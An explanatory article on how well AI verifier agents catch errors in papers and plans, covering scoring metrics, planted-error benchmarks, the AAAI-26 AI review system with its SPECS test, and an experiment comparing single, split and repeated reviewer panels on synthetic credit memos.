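# Can AI reviewers catch errors in plans and papers written by other AI systems?

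## What verifier agents are asked to do and how their reviews are scored

A verifier agent is a language model with its own instructions, and sometimes its own tools, that checks the work of another agent or a person. Conferences, companies and research groups now use these agents to check study plans, reports and scientific papers, partly because there are no longer enough human readers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to three large machine-learning conferences rose from 23,838 in 2023 to 45,354 in 2025. Some of the work that now needs checking comes from AI systems that plan, run and write up studies. Researchers can measure whether one AI system catches another's mistakes, but most measurements so far use human-written papers in which the researchers planted errors.

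### Four reviewers, one study

Suppose an agent drafts a plan for a study of 400 night-shift nurses. Half will get a text message with sleep advice each evening, and the study will compare how long the two groups sleep. The agent later analyses the data and writes the paper. Four verifier agents read the plan and then the paper. They work in parallel without seeing each other's notes, and each looks for one kind of fault, called a dimension.

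| Dimension | Error in the paper | What a reviewer needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Nurses who opened more messages slept longer, and the conclusion is that the messages caused the extra sleep | The text alone |
| Internal consistency | 400 nurses in the abstract, 380 in the results table | The text alone, but all of it |
| Factual accuracy | A gain of 40 minutes for an earlier trial that in fact found 14 | The report of the earlier trial |
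| Compliance with written rules | No count of dropouts in each group, which the journal requires | The journal's rules |

The plan can have the same kinds of faults. It might propose to compare only the nurses who open the messages, budget for 300 nurses instead of 400, misquote the earlier trial, or lack the consent procedure that an ethics board requires. These faults are easier to fix in a plan, because nobody has sent a message yet. The missing dropout count and the missing consent procedure are omissions. They don't make any sentence wrong, so a reviewer has to know what should be there to notice them.

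No model, however capable, can do the job reliably without the material in the right-hand column. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a small example. An assistant had retrieved three passages about building costs and then told a user that the passages were not enough to determine the average price of adding a second floor. A judge model that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in all three runs. When the researchers added the passages, the same model pointed to one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

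Some errors may leave no sign in the paper itself. If the agent's analysis script silently dropped the 20 nurses who slept least, the paper's numbers could still be consistent with each other, and only the script or the raw data would reveal the mistake. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) excludes such errors from its test set, such as bugs in code, unreliable raw data or an error in a core reference, because someone reading only the manuscript would be unlikely to detect them.

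A fault can fall under more than one of the four dimensions. One planted error in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) adds "(p = 0.08)" to the claim that a method significantly outperforms its baseline. A p-value above 0.05 is conventionally not significant, so a logic reviewer, a consistency reviewer and a compliance reviewer could each reasonably report the error.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, a working paper reviewer that divides its checks among four parallel modules: citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues. The citations module downloads cited papers and compares claims with them. The mathematics module sends equations to computer-algebra software, and the numbers module recomputes totals, ratios and percentages in Python. These recomputations are coded checks, in which ordinary software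 applies a fixed rule and no language model decides the result. Language models still choose which statements to check, so even exact recomputation can miss errors in numbers they didn't select.

### One list of checks, three ways to hand it out

A list of six checks, for example, can be assigned to reviewers in three ways. One reviewer can do all six in a single model call. A panel of three can split the list, with two checks each, which follows common engineering advice about separate calls, or repeat it, with every reviewer doing all six. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) tested all three arrangements on the same documents. This is the right comparison because a split panel should have to beat both a single reviewer using one call and a repeated panel using the same number of calls as the split panel.

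In a split panel, each check gets one verdict, so there is nothing to vote on. A repeated panel produces three verdicts on each check, and the designer has to decide whether one flag is enough or two are needed. Accepting every flag gives a person more to read, as Jayaram and colleagues illustrate. Suppose a model raises ten possible issues in each pass and has a one-in-ten chance per pass of finding the critical error. Ten passes leave a person with about 100 issues to read for, on average, one critical find. If the passes are independent, there is still a 35 percent chance that none of them finds the error.

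A merging step then combines the separate findings into one report. In Skepthical, a model from one company merges two general reviews written by models from two other companies, removes duplicates and makes the severity labels consistent. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives different segments of a paper to different reviewing agents, and a synthesis agent combines their reports, removes repetitions and searches the web for signs that a reviewer has invented a theorem or a reference. Merging can improve a review, but it can also lose findings. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports some failures in which a reviewing agent recorded an error in its own log but left it out of the final review, so an author who reads only that review cannot tell that the error was found.

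### The scores

Counting a reviewer's individual findings is a more informative way to judge it than using the overall grade it gives a paper. In the *PaperAnchor* (2026) experiment, language-model reviewers quoted wrong numbers that the researchers had planted, yet five such errors lowered the review score by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

In a hypothetical example, reviewers A and B each check the same 200 statements from papers like the one on nurses. Of these statements, 40 are wrong and 160 are right.

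| | Errors flagged (of 40) | Correct statements flagged (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 28 | 8 |
| Reviewer B | 24 | 4 |
| A or B or both | 34 | 12 |

Recall is the share of the errors that a reviewer catches, which is 70 percent for A (28 of 40) and 60 percent for B (24 of 40). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that a reviewer flags as wrong, which is 5 percent for A (8 of 160) and 2.5 percent for B (4 of 160). Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that point to real errors, which is 78 percent for A (28 of 36) and 86 percent for B (24 of 28).

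Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of correct items that the reviewer leaves alone. Reviewer A scores (70 + 95)/2, or 82.5 percent, and reviewer B scores just under 79 percent. A reviewer that flags everything or nothing scores 50 percent. Kumar and colleagues used this score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how much access to the source material helps a reviewer. Three judge models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, barely above chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

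Pooled recall is the share of errors that at least one of several reviewers catches, which in this example is 34/40, or 85 percent. If A and B missed errors independently, both would miss the same error 12 percent of the time (30 percent of 40 percent), and together they would catch 88 percent. Shared errors, which are mistakes that reviewers make on the same items, lower that figure. The gain from pooling can still be large. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best single system caught 71, while all systems together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) report 71.6 percent for their best model and 83.3 percent for all their models pooled.

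But combining the reviews also combines their false alarms. Together, A and B flag 12 correct statements, which gives a false-alarm rate of 7.5 percent and a precision of 34/46, or 74 percent, worse than either reviewer alone. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so these figures cannot be calculated for his 93.

When the pooled reviewers are repeated runs of one model, researchers often call the result pass@K, where K is the number of runs. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reported a pass@K of 18.4 percent for one run of OpenAI's o3, by now an old model, and 37.8 percent for four. Litvak reran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors. The gain from repeated runs probably depends on the model, its settings and the errors.

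The phrase "false-positive rate" does not always mean the false-alarm rate above. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of flags on unaltered papers that their judges rule clearly false. The two measures can differ widely. Reviewer A flags 5 percent of the correct statements, but 22 percent of its flags (8 of 36) are false.

### Why precision collapses when errors are rare

If reviewer A keeps its 70 percent recall and 5 percent false-alarm rate on cleaner documents, the counts over 10,000 statements are as follows.

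| Share of statements that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,400 | 400 | 78% |
| 5% | 350 | 475 | 42% |
| 1% | 70 | 495 | 12% |

A reviewer's precision falls when there are fewer errors to find, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. If *p* is the share of statements that are wrong, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-alarm rate, precision is *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*). As *p* shrinks, correct statements flagged by mistake, the (1 − *p*)*F* term, make up more of everything the reviewer flags.

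Liu did this calculation for models he had tested on synthetic credit memos, where 37 percent of the checks concerned a real defect. Claude Haiku 5.5, working as a single reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent, had a precision of 97 percent on those memos. If its rates carried over to documents with defects in 5 percent of checks, its precision would be 77 percent, and at 2 percent it would be 56 percent. For Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with a false-alarm rate of 16 percent, the corresponding precisions are 69, 17 and 7 percent. Precision is therefore higher on a test with many errors per page, and a reader should check how common errors were before relying on it. Recall, false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy are easier to compare across tests because their formulas do not contain *p*, but precision determines what share of the flags a person reads will be false alarms.

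### Where the right answers come from

Computing any of these scores requires knowing which statements are wrong. Researchers establish this by planting errors, collecting errors that authors have admitted, or treating human reviews as the answer key.

Planting errors gives the most control. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, a language model proposes an edit to the source file of a real paper, and software accepts the edit only if it changes the text in exactly one place and the paper still compiles. One edit changed the number of galaxies from about 290,000 to 29,000 in the body of a paper but left the larger number in the abstract. Not every edit creates an error, however. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

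The designer also partly controls how hard the test is. Litvak's first set was too easy for the models, and he made harder errors by deleting text as well as altering it. He points out that nobody knows how closely such errors resemble natural ones or how often each kind occurs in real papers.

Planted errors are of little use for measuring precision, because the original paper has faults of its own that nobody has listed. A flag that matches no planted error may be a false alarm or one of these unlisted faults. *To Err Is Human* (2025) therefore measured recall with 90 planted errors and precision with a manual check of 316 flags on published papers. Liu instead had a program write every memo, so that each check had a known answer, but this made the documents rather artificial.

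Son and colleagues assembled 91 errors from 83 papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. They kept only errors that the original authors had acknowledged, so the errors are real. But the collection leans towards mistakes that readers can find, because someone had to notice each error before the author could concede it, and the researchers required that it be visible in the manuscript. A paper could also contain errors that weren't on the list, but Son and colleagues counted every flag outside it as false, because their case studies suggested that unlisted real errors were very unlikely. That may have been fair to models whose best precision was 6.1 percent, but with stronger reviewers it risks counting correct findings as false.

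Agreement with human reviewers is the weakest of these standards. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) defines "human overlap" as the share of the human reviewer's points that the AI reviewer also raises, and warns that points outside the overlap may be AI insights, AI errors or human errors. Human reviewers also overlap little with one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. One human reviewer raised 25.8 percent of another's points and an AI reviewer raised 27.1 percent, so the AI's low score was about as good as a human's. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82 percent of those correct. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) also cites controlled studies in which expert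 reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance.

### When a language model marks the answers

Reviews are written in prose, so someone has to decide whether a remark like "the sample size looks odd" counts as finding the planted error. Researchers usually leave these thousands of decisions to another language model, and the result depends on how lenient that model is. Jayaram and colleagues accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error. On 29 mathematical errors from Son and colleagues' collection, a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 percent and the full Google tool found 89.7 percent. The best model in the original study had found 21.1 percent, but on a wider mix of errors and under a stricter grader, so the difference does not measure progress alone. Kumar and colleagues report results under both a strict and a generous matching rule because the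 two disagree. Even a rule that looks strict can give undeserved credit. In *PaperAnchor*, about one in ten reviews of an unaltered paper happened to quote the wrong value planted in the altered version.

Zubeldia and colleagues provide the fullest check of the models used to score reviews. Their three judge models, from different companies, agreed closely on whether a review had found a planted error, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. On one paper, a human annotator who did not know the judges' verdicts agreed with them on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the judges credited a catch that the human rejected, which raised measured recall on that paper from 31.1 to 34.8 percent. Correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when the judges had to decide, without an answer key, whether general criticisms of unaltered papers were right. False-alarm figures for free-form reviews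 are therefore less reliable than recall figures.

Researchers can correct for a grader's mistakes if they have measured its error rates. Kim and colleagues used a model to judge whether pairs of criticisms matched. In a hand-labelled sample, it correctly identified 87.1 percent of matches and 96.8 percent of non-matches. If it reported that 6 percent of pairs match, the standard correction would give (0.06 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 3.3 percent. Because matches between reviewers are rare, wrongly accepting only about 3 in 100 non-matches nearly doubles the reported number of matches.

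## The AAAI-26 conference: a review system with a separate stage for each kind of fault

AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was the first major conference to give an official AI review to every paper that entered full review. It received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice the previous year's number, and recruited more than 28,000 people to review them and oversee the reviewing. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built, which reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers in full review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call this deployment the largest to date.

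People submitted these papers, though some authors probably used AI tools. Each paper got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and human committee members made every decision. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

### From the PDF to the final review

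The system first converted all images in a paper to the same resolution. It then used olmOCR, a text-recognition model, to make a second copy of the paper in which equations appear as LaTeX code and tables keep their layout. The reviewing model received both copies because in early tests it had misread mathematical notation and tables when given only the PDF.

GPT-5, now an old model, then went through the paper in five stages.

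| Stage | What the model looked for | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Whether the paper identifies a gap in earlier work and supports its main claim | None |
| Presentation | Clarity, organisation and readability | None |
| Evaluations | Weak baselines, datasets, metrics or statistical evidence | Python |
| Correctness | Mistakes in equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python |
| Significance | Closely related published work and missing comparisons | Web search |

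These stages only partly match the four dimensions of the night-shift example. Faults of logic and internal consistency could come up in several stages. Factual accuracy got less attention. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the literature search was mainly meant to find related work, and the system was not designed to check references, so a paper that misquoted an earlier trial might have passed. The conference checked compliance with its own rules mostly outside the AI review.

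After the five stages, the model compiled their findings into a draft with a fixed structure, including a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references. In a self-critique step, it reread the draft against the paper and flagged unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations. It then wrote the final review, bringing the total to at least eight model calls per paper.

Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked each finished review for offensive language, signs of bias, clues to the authors' identities and missing sections, and the researchers inspected every review it flagged. It did not have the paper, so it could not check whether a criticism was true. Most of the problems it found were in the submissions themselves, such as acknowledgments or links that revealed the authors' identities. The researchers also checked 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews for invented references.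 They found one mistake, a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

The system divided the review by dimension, as a split panel does, but ran its stages in sequence, giving each one the instructions and results of all earlier stages. The story stage had only the paper, while the significance stage also had four sets of notes. The correctness stage can therefore follow up a doubtful claim that the story stage noticed. However, an early misreading can influence every later stage, and none of them gives a fully independent second opinion. Skepthical, the paper reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, runs its modules in parallel, which avoids that risk but prevents them from building on each other's findings in the same way.

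### The SPECS benchmark

To measure what the system catches, Biswas and colleagues built SPECS, a test named after the initials of the five stages. They took 120 papers with publicly available LaTeX source from the previous year's conference. For each kind of error, they gave GPT-5.4 a description, examples and a paper's source, and asked it to make an edit that a reviewer should catch. Edits for the evaluations stage include missing baselines, missing metrics and misinterpreted data. Software accepted an edit only if the original passage was at the location the model gave and the altered paper still compiled. This produced 783 planted errors, each in its own copy of a paper.

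The researchers then compared three kinds of review: one written from a single prompt with no intermediate stages (the baseline), the output of the stage designed for that kind of error (the targeted stage), and the final review. A judge model counted a planted error as caught only if the review explicitly identified it and a passage in the review backed this up. Two people checked 40 of these verdicts, and both agreed with 39.

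| Kind of planted error | Number | Baseline | Targeted stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

In total, the single-prompt baseline caught 336 errors, the targeted stages 481 and the final reviews 500. The stages helped most with story and significance errors, which the baseline usually missed. They helped least with correctness errors. The baseline already caught 61 percent of those, and the extra 8 points from a dedicated stage with Python could be chance (p = 0.058). Perhaps a model asked for a general review already checks the equations, but needs a separate instruction to examine the paper's problem, claims and place in the literature closely.

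The final reviews still missed 283 of the 783 errors, but some of these may not have been worth reporting. Two people independently inspected 35 planted errors and agreed that 22 were valid errors that a review should mention. The 22 included 6 of the 7 correctness errors and 5 of the 6 story errors, but only 5 of the 8 evaluation errors, 3 of the 7 presentation errors and 3 of the 7 significance errors. The low recall on presentation and significance may therefore be partly due to planted errors that a review didn't need to mention, but the sample is too small to correct the recall figures.

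Biswas and colleagues also measured how often each stage caught each kind of error, giving 25 detection rates. For every kind of error, the stage designed to find it caught the largest share. This is good evidence that the stages did different work, since five copies of one general reviewer would have had roughly equal rates for each kind. It is weaker evidence that each stage was better at noticing its own kind of error, because a model instructed to write about significance may notice a wrong equation and leave it out. The later stages also received the earlier notes, so their rates don't show what they would have found alone.

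The stages overlapped enough that one could catch errors another missed. The stage targeting evaluation errors caught 107 of them, while the final review caught 120. The additional errors must have been caught by the other stages or by the drafting and self-critique steps.

### Findings lost before the final review

The significance stage caught 82 of 154 significance errors, but the final review reported only 69. If the final review also found some errors that the stage had missed, it must have left out more than 13 that the stage had caught. Biswas and colleagues confirm that the final review left out some correctly identified errors. But they tested the two results only against the baseline, not against each other, so part of the drop could be chance.

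The final review may also have left out some errors because they were too minor to mention, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The inspectors agreed on only 3 of the 7 significance errors they checked by hand, which gives this explanation some support. But they agreed on just as few presentation errors, and the final review reported more of those than the targeted stage did (98 against 90).

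The self-critique step, which compared the draft with the paper and flagged unsupported claims, may have contributed. Findings from the significance stage often depend on other papers that the model found on the web, so this step could have flagged correct criticisms as unsupported. Comparing the drafts before and after self-critique would test this conjecture. Summarising may also have made specific criticisms vague. If "an earlier method already does this" becomes "the discussion of related work could be stronger", the judge model would rightly count the error as missed, and the author would lose the useful part of the criticism.

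Even a single reviewer can leave out errors it has found, as the agent in *ProReviewer* did with some of the errors it logged. On 115 papers, each with one planted logical error, the agent's final reviews mentioned 27 percent of the errors. The agent has to cite a log entry for every strength and weakness in its review, and in a hand check of 120 such points, the cited entries supported 98.3 percent. This rule stops the agent from making a criticism without a log entry, but doesn't require it to report every error it logs.

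Other systems have related problems. *AstroReview* (2025), which tested AI review of telescope proposals, found that adding several reviewers and a model to combine their reports improved accuracy only slightly, because the combined report often differed from the individual assessments. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that in general multi-agent systems, blending several outputs into one did far worse than selecting the best output. Selecting the best review would not be enough for a paper, because it would discard errors that only the other reviewers found. Strict length limits can also hurt error detection. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, two systems that report only their 5 to 10 most important comments caught fewer planted errors than a single plain prompt.

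Ordinary software could check that no findings disappear without a record when the stages' results are merged. Each stage would number its findings, and the merging step would have to either include each finding in the review or list it as rejected, with a reason. The software could then confirm that no number is missing, although it couldn't judge whether the reasons were good. The list of rejected findings could go to the editor instead of the author, so that the review would not get longer.

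### More calls, longer instructions and no count of false alarms

The full system gained 21 points overall over the baseline, but it made at least eight model calls per paper and the baseline made only one. The extra computation may account for some of the gain, so the result does not show that dividing the review by dimension helped. Liu compared arrangements that use the same number of calls, but Biswas and colleagues did not.

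More detailed instructions may also account for some of the gain on SPECS. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of reviewing instructions, using a single model call in both cases. The longer prompt raised recall from 37 to 53 percent on astrophysics papers and from 44 to 72 percent on machine-learning papers. These gains are about as large as the one on SPECS, although the planted errors were different.

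The same study compared Skepthical with single calls using the long prompt. On machine-learning papers, Skepthical caught 77 percent of the planted errors and a single GPT-5.5 call caught 81 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Skepthical did better on astrophysics papers, with 71 percent against 61 percent. Its largest lead there was on citation errors, where it always opened the cited papers. A coding agent with the same instructions and access to the same papers never retrieved any of them. Separate reviewers therefore seem most useful when they force a check that a model would otherwise skip. According to AAAI's FAQ, the model at AAAI-26 could decide when and how to use its tools, so it may also have skipped some checks.

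Biswas and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so the AAAI-26 system's false-alarm rate is unknown. Zubeldia and colleagues note the same gap in their survey of earlier work. The gap matters for the comparison because a longer review has more chances to include the planted error, even if most of its extra criticisms are wrong. Biswas and colleagues could have estimated the rate by running both arrangements on the 120 unaltered papers and having experts check what they flagged. Zubeldia and colleagues checked Skepthical's flags with a panel of models and coded checks, and judged 2.8 percent of the flags on astrophysics papers and 4.0 percent of those on machine-learning papers clearly false.

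### What authors and committee members thought

The survey gives some indirect evidence about wrong criticisms. Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each review they saw, human or AI. There were 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from −2 to 2, and Biswas and colleagues compared the averages on nine criteria.

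AI reviews did better on six of them. The largest advantages were in accurately identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and to the research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48). AI reviews did worse on the other three. Respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Respondents therefore thought the AI both found and made more errors than human reviewers, as one would expect from a reviewer with higher recall and more false alarms. But these are impressions, and nobody checked the individual criticisms.

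The overall averages can also mislead because they combine authors' and committee members' responses in different proportions. Authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews. If authors gave every review a 0 for thoroughness and committee members gave every review a 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even though neither group saw any difference. The separate results for each group avoid this problem. Biswas and colleagues report that the differences were consistently larger among authors than among committee members, so the committee members' results are probably the more cautious guide.

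About half of the committee members who responded (49.4 percent) agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would likely have caught, and 14.0 percent disagreed. Nearly as many (46.6 percent) agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3 percent disagreed. These results support using AI and human reviews together. Authors were less convinced that the AI review added something. Of those, 34.4 percent agreed that it raised important points the human reviews had omitted, and 37.6 percent disagreed. Only 13.8 percent of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

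Across both groups, 53.9 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 percent did not. The survey was voluntary, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Even if every response concerned a different review, the survey covered less than 9 percent of the 22,977 AI reviews, and authors' responses covered at most 2.5 percent. Of the respondents, 57.8 percent said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful before they saw them. Respondents also knew which reviews came from the AI, so their general opinion of AI could have raised or lowered their ratings.

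In the 320 usable written comments, the most common complaint specific to the pilot was that AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. This fits the SPECS results, in which significance errors had the lowest recall. The next most common complaints were nitpicking and excessive length. Length may be a bigger problem at journals. The biologist Heng Li points out in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) that journals usually require authors to answer reviews point by point, whereas AAAI-26 did not require this for the AI review. Authors who had to answer 20 minor comments might find a review less helpful than authors who could skip them.

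## The credit-memo experiment: one reviewer or three in parallel

The AAAI-26 system's gains could have come from its extra model calls, so they don't show whether dividing the work helps. Many designers assume it does. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), a developer guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, says that language models generally do better on complex tasks when each consideration gets its own call, but gives no data. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) repeats the advice in a milder form, also without data, and recommends trying a single agent first.

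In October 2026, Liu tested a narrow version of the advice. Liu kept the model, the documents and the wording of the checks the same, and varied only how the checks were divided among calls.

### 300 memos with known defects

The documents are credit assessment memos, in which a lender records whether a customer can afford a loan. A program generated all 300 from templates and a public dataset of credit-card customers, so neither a person nor a language model wrote them. Each memo has about 1,100 words, and the reviewer checks it against six requirements. For example, every income figure in the affordability calculation must match the one in the employment section (R1), every written-out sum involving income must be correct (R3), and every income multiple quoted for the credit limit must follow from the limit and the income (R4).

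Six requirements on 300 memos make 1,800 verdicts, which Liu calls cells. Of these, 1,136 are clean and 664 contain a defect of one of three kinds:

- **Bare (205).** Two statements of the same fact conflict, with no reason given. One memo has a monthly income of NT$23,200, and later a ratio based on a monthly income of NT$46,900.
- **Masked (229).** The conflict comes with an explanation. Another memo has a monthly income of NT$37,000 but bases the affordability test on NT$31,700, described as the income without NT$5,300 of overtime. The subtraction is right, but the memo still breaks R1.
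- **Arithmetic (230).** A written-out sum or ratio is wrong.

Liu accepted a label only when three sources agreed: the program that wrote the memo, a second program that recomputed the answer from the finished text, and Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model than any in the test.

Four models then reviewed every memo in four arrangements. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

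| Arrangement | What each call receives | Calls per memo |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | All six requirements | 1 |
| Split panel | Two of the six requirements | 3 |
| Informed split panel | Two requirements to judge, and the other four with a note that other reviewers judge them | 3 |
| Repeated panel | All six requirements every time | 3 |

Every call receives the whole memo. The agents have no tools and do not communicate, and no later step merges their outputs. The repeated panel is the fair baseline for the split panel because both make three calls. Liu scored the repeated panel in two ways, first counting a flag if any of the three calls raised it, then counting it only if a majority did.

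### More defects caught, more false alarms

The first number in each cell below is recall and the second is the false-alarm rate, both in percent.

| Arrangement | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 61.3 / 16.0 | 79.2 / 4.7 | 82.5 / 1.3 | 99.4 / 0.0 |
| Split panel | 73.3 / 25.4 | 83.4 / 7.6 | 87.7 / 2.5 | 99.1 / 1.3 |
| Informed split panel | 75.3 / 27.3 | 81.5 / 6.2 | 85.8 / 1.3 | 99.4 / 0.3 |
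| Repeated, majority | 58.9 / 14.0 | 84.0 / 4.8 | 84.3 / 0.3 | 99.7 / 0.0 |
| Repeated, any flag | 85.4 / 35.1 | 95.6 / 17.4 | 92.9 / 2.9 | 100.0 / 0.1 |

The next table gives balanced accuracy. Its last column gives the amount of text the models read and wrote, in tokens, as a multiple of the single agent's.

| Arrangement | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
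| Single agent | 0.726 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Split panel | 0.740 | 0.879 | 0.926 | 0.989 | 2.2–2.4 |
| Informed split panel | 0.740 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.996 | 2.3–2.6 |
| Repeated, majority | 0.724 | 0.896 | 0.920 | 0.998 | 3.0–3.1 |
| Repeated, any flag | 0.751 | 0.891 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 3.0–3.1 |

Splitting the list raised recall on the three models that had room to improve, by 8 to 10 points on masked defects. It also raised false alarms on all four models, although the increase on Haiku was not statistically significant at the strict threshold Liu had set in advance. The two effects nearly cancelled, changing balanced accuracy by at most 0.02. Sonnet's single agent already caught almost every defect. Its split panel caught two fewer and raised 15 false alarms, while the single agent raised none.

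Splitting the list also lowered recall on some requirements, which the totals don't show. Haiku's recall rose from 80 to 99 percent on statements about the repayment record but fell from 70 to 63 percent on income multiples. A designer who splits a checklist should therefore look at the results for each check separately, because recall may have fallen on the one that matters most.

Perhaps the split panel only flags more readily and is no better at telling defects from correct statements. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the threshold for flagging is *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2, where *H* is recall (Liu's notation), *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. For Haiku, *c* falls from 0.64 with a single agent to 0.40 with the split panel, while *d′* barely changes,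 from 3.15 to 3.13. The other two models with room to improve show the same pattern, but the margins of error on *d′* are wide enough that a real improvement is possible.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between moving along a curve and raising it in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They studied judge models that check AI-written clinical notes for missing facts. Rewording the prompt and voting only moved the judges along the curve. They raised the curve with a pipeline that first listed the facts to look for and then asked for a separate yes-or-no verdict on each one. This pipeline divides the task more thoroughly than Liu's does, with an extra stage and a stricter answer format, so the two results are compatible.

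### Asking the same agent three times

Under the any-flag rule, the repeated panel caught more defects than the split panel on all four models, and its balanced accuracy was at least as high. The comparison is cleanest on the two Claude models, where the advantage was 0.024 for Haiku and 0.011 for Sonnet. On the Qwen models, Liu ran the repeated calls at a higher temperature, which makes answers more varied and may explain some of the difference.

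The any-flag rule catches more defects than the majority rule but also raises more false alarms. If one call has a 30 percent chance of catching a particular defect, at least one of three calls will catch it 66 percent of the time, but a majority will catch it only 22 percent of the time, less often than a single call. If one call has a 5 percent chance of flagging a particular correct statement, the any-flag rule will flag it 14 percent of the time and the majority rule less than 1 percent of the time.

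In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to check the work of coding agents. On about 80 percent of the checks, the model was usually right, and voting made it right almost every time. On the other 20 percent, it was usually wrong, and voting made it less accurate. A single call got 10.5 percent of those checks right, and a majority vote of nine calls got none.

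Repeating a call can help only when the answers differ. The three calls disagreed on 39 percent of cells for the smaller Qwen model, 11 percent for Haiku and less than 1 percent for Sonnet. Such low disagreement may be why Litvak's repeated runs on psychology papers found nothing new. Some mistakes also occurred in every arrangement. The smaller Qwen model flagged more than half of the correct income multiples whether it had two requirements or six, because it treated a multiple rounded to one decimal place as an error.

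### Real errors filed under the wrong requirement

Liu read the 15 false alarms from Sonnet's split panel, and most came from the agent responsible for R1, which requires every income figure in the affordability calculation to match the employment section. When a sentence adds a housing allowance to the monthly income, the agent flags the total as a mismatch. That sentence belongs under R3, which covers sums, but the R1 agent wasn't given R3. The single agent has both requirements and doesn't make this mistake.

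Liu added the informed split panel after seeing this. It cut false alarms from 15 to 3 on Sonnet and from 28 to 15 on Haiku, where the single agent also raised 15. It did not help the smaller Qwen model. On Haiku and the larger Qwen model, recall was about 2 points lower than in the ordinary split panel, which could be chance. The experiment cannot show whether the longer list helps an agent recognise what belongs to other reviewers, or whether mentioning them just makes it more cautious.

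A person reading the review would not consider many of these flags false alarms. In 17 of the 28 from Haiku's split panel, the agent quoted a sentence that did violate a requirement, but one assigned to another agent. Only 1 of the single agent's 15 false alarms was similarly misfiled. Without the misfiled flags, Haiku's split panel has 11 false alarms and its single agent has 14, so splitting no longer appears to increase false alarms on that model. The increase also shrinks on the other three models, but the smaller Qwen model still raises far more false alarms when the list is split. Liu matched the quotations by their text and checked only twelve flags by hand, so the counts are approximate. A merging step could compare each quoted sentence with all six requirements and move misfiled flags to the correct requirement.

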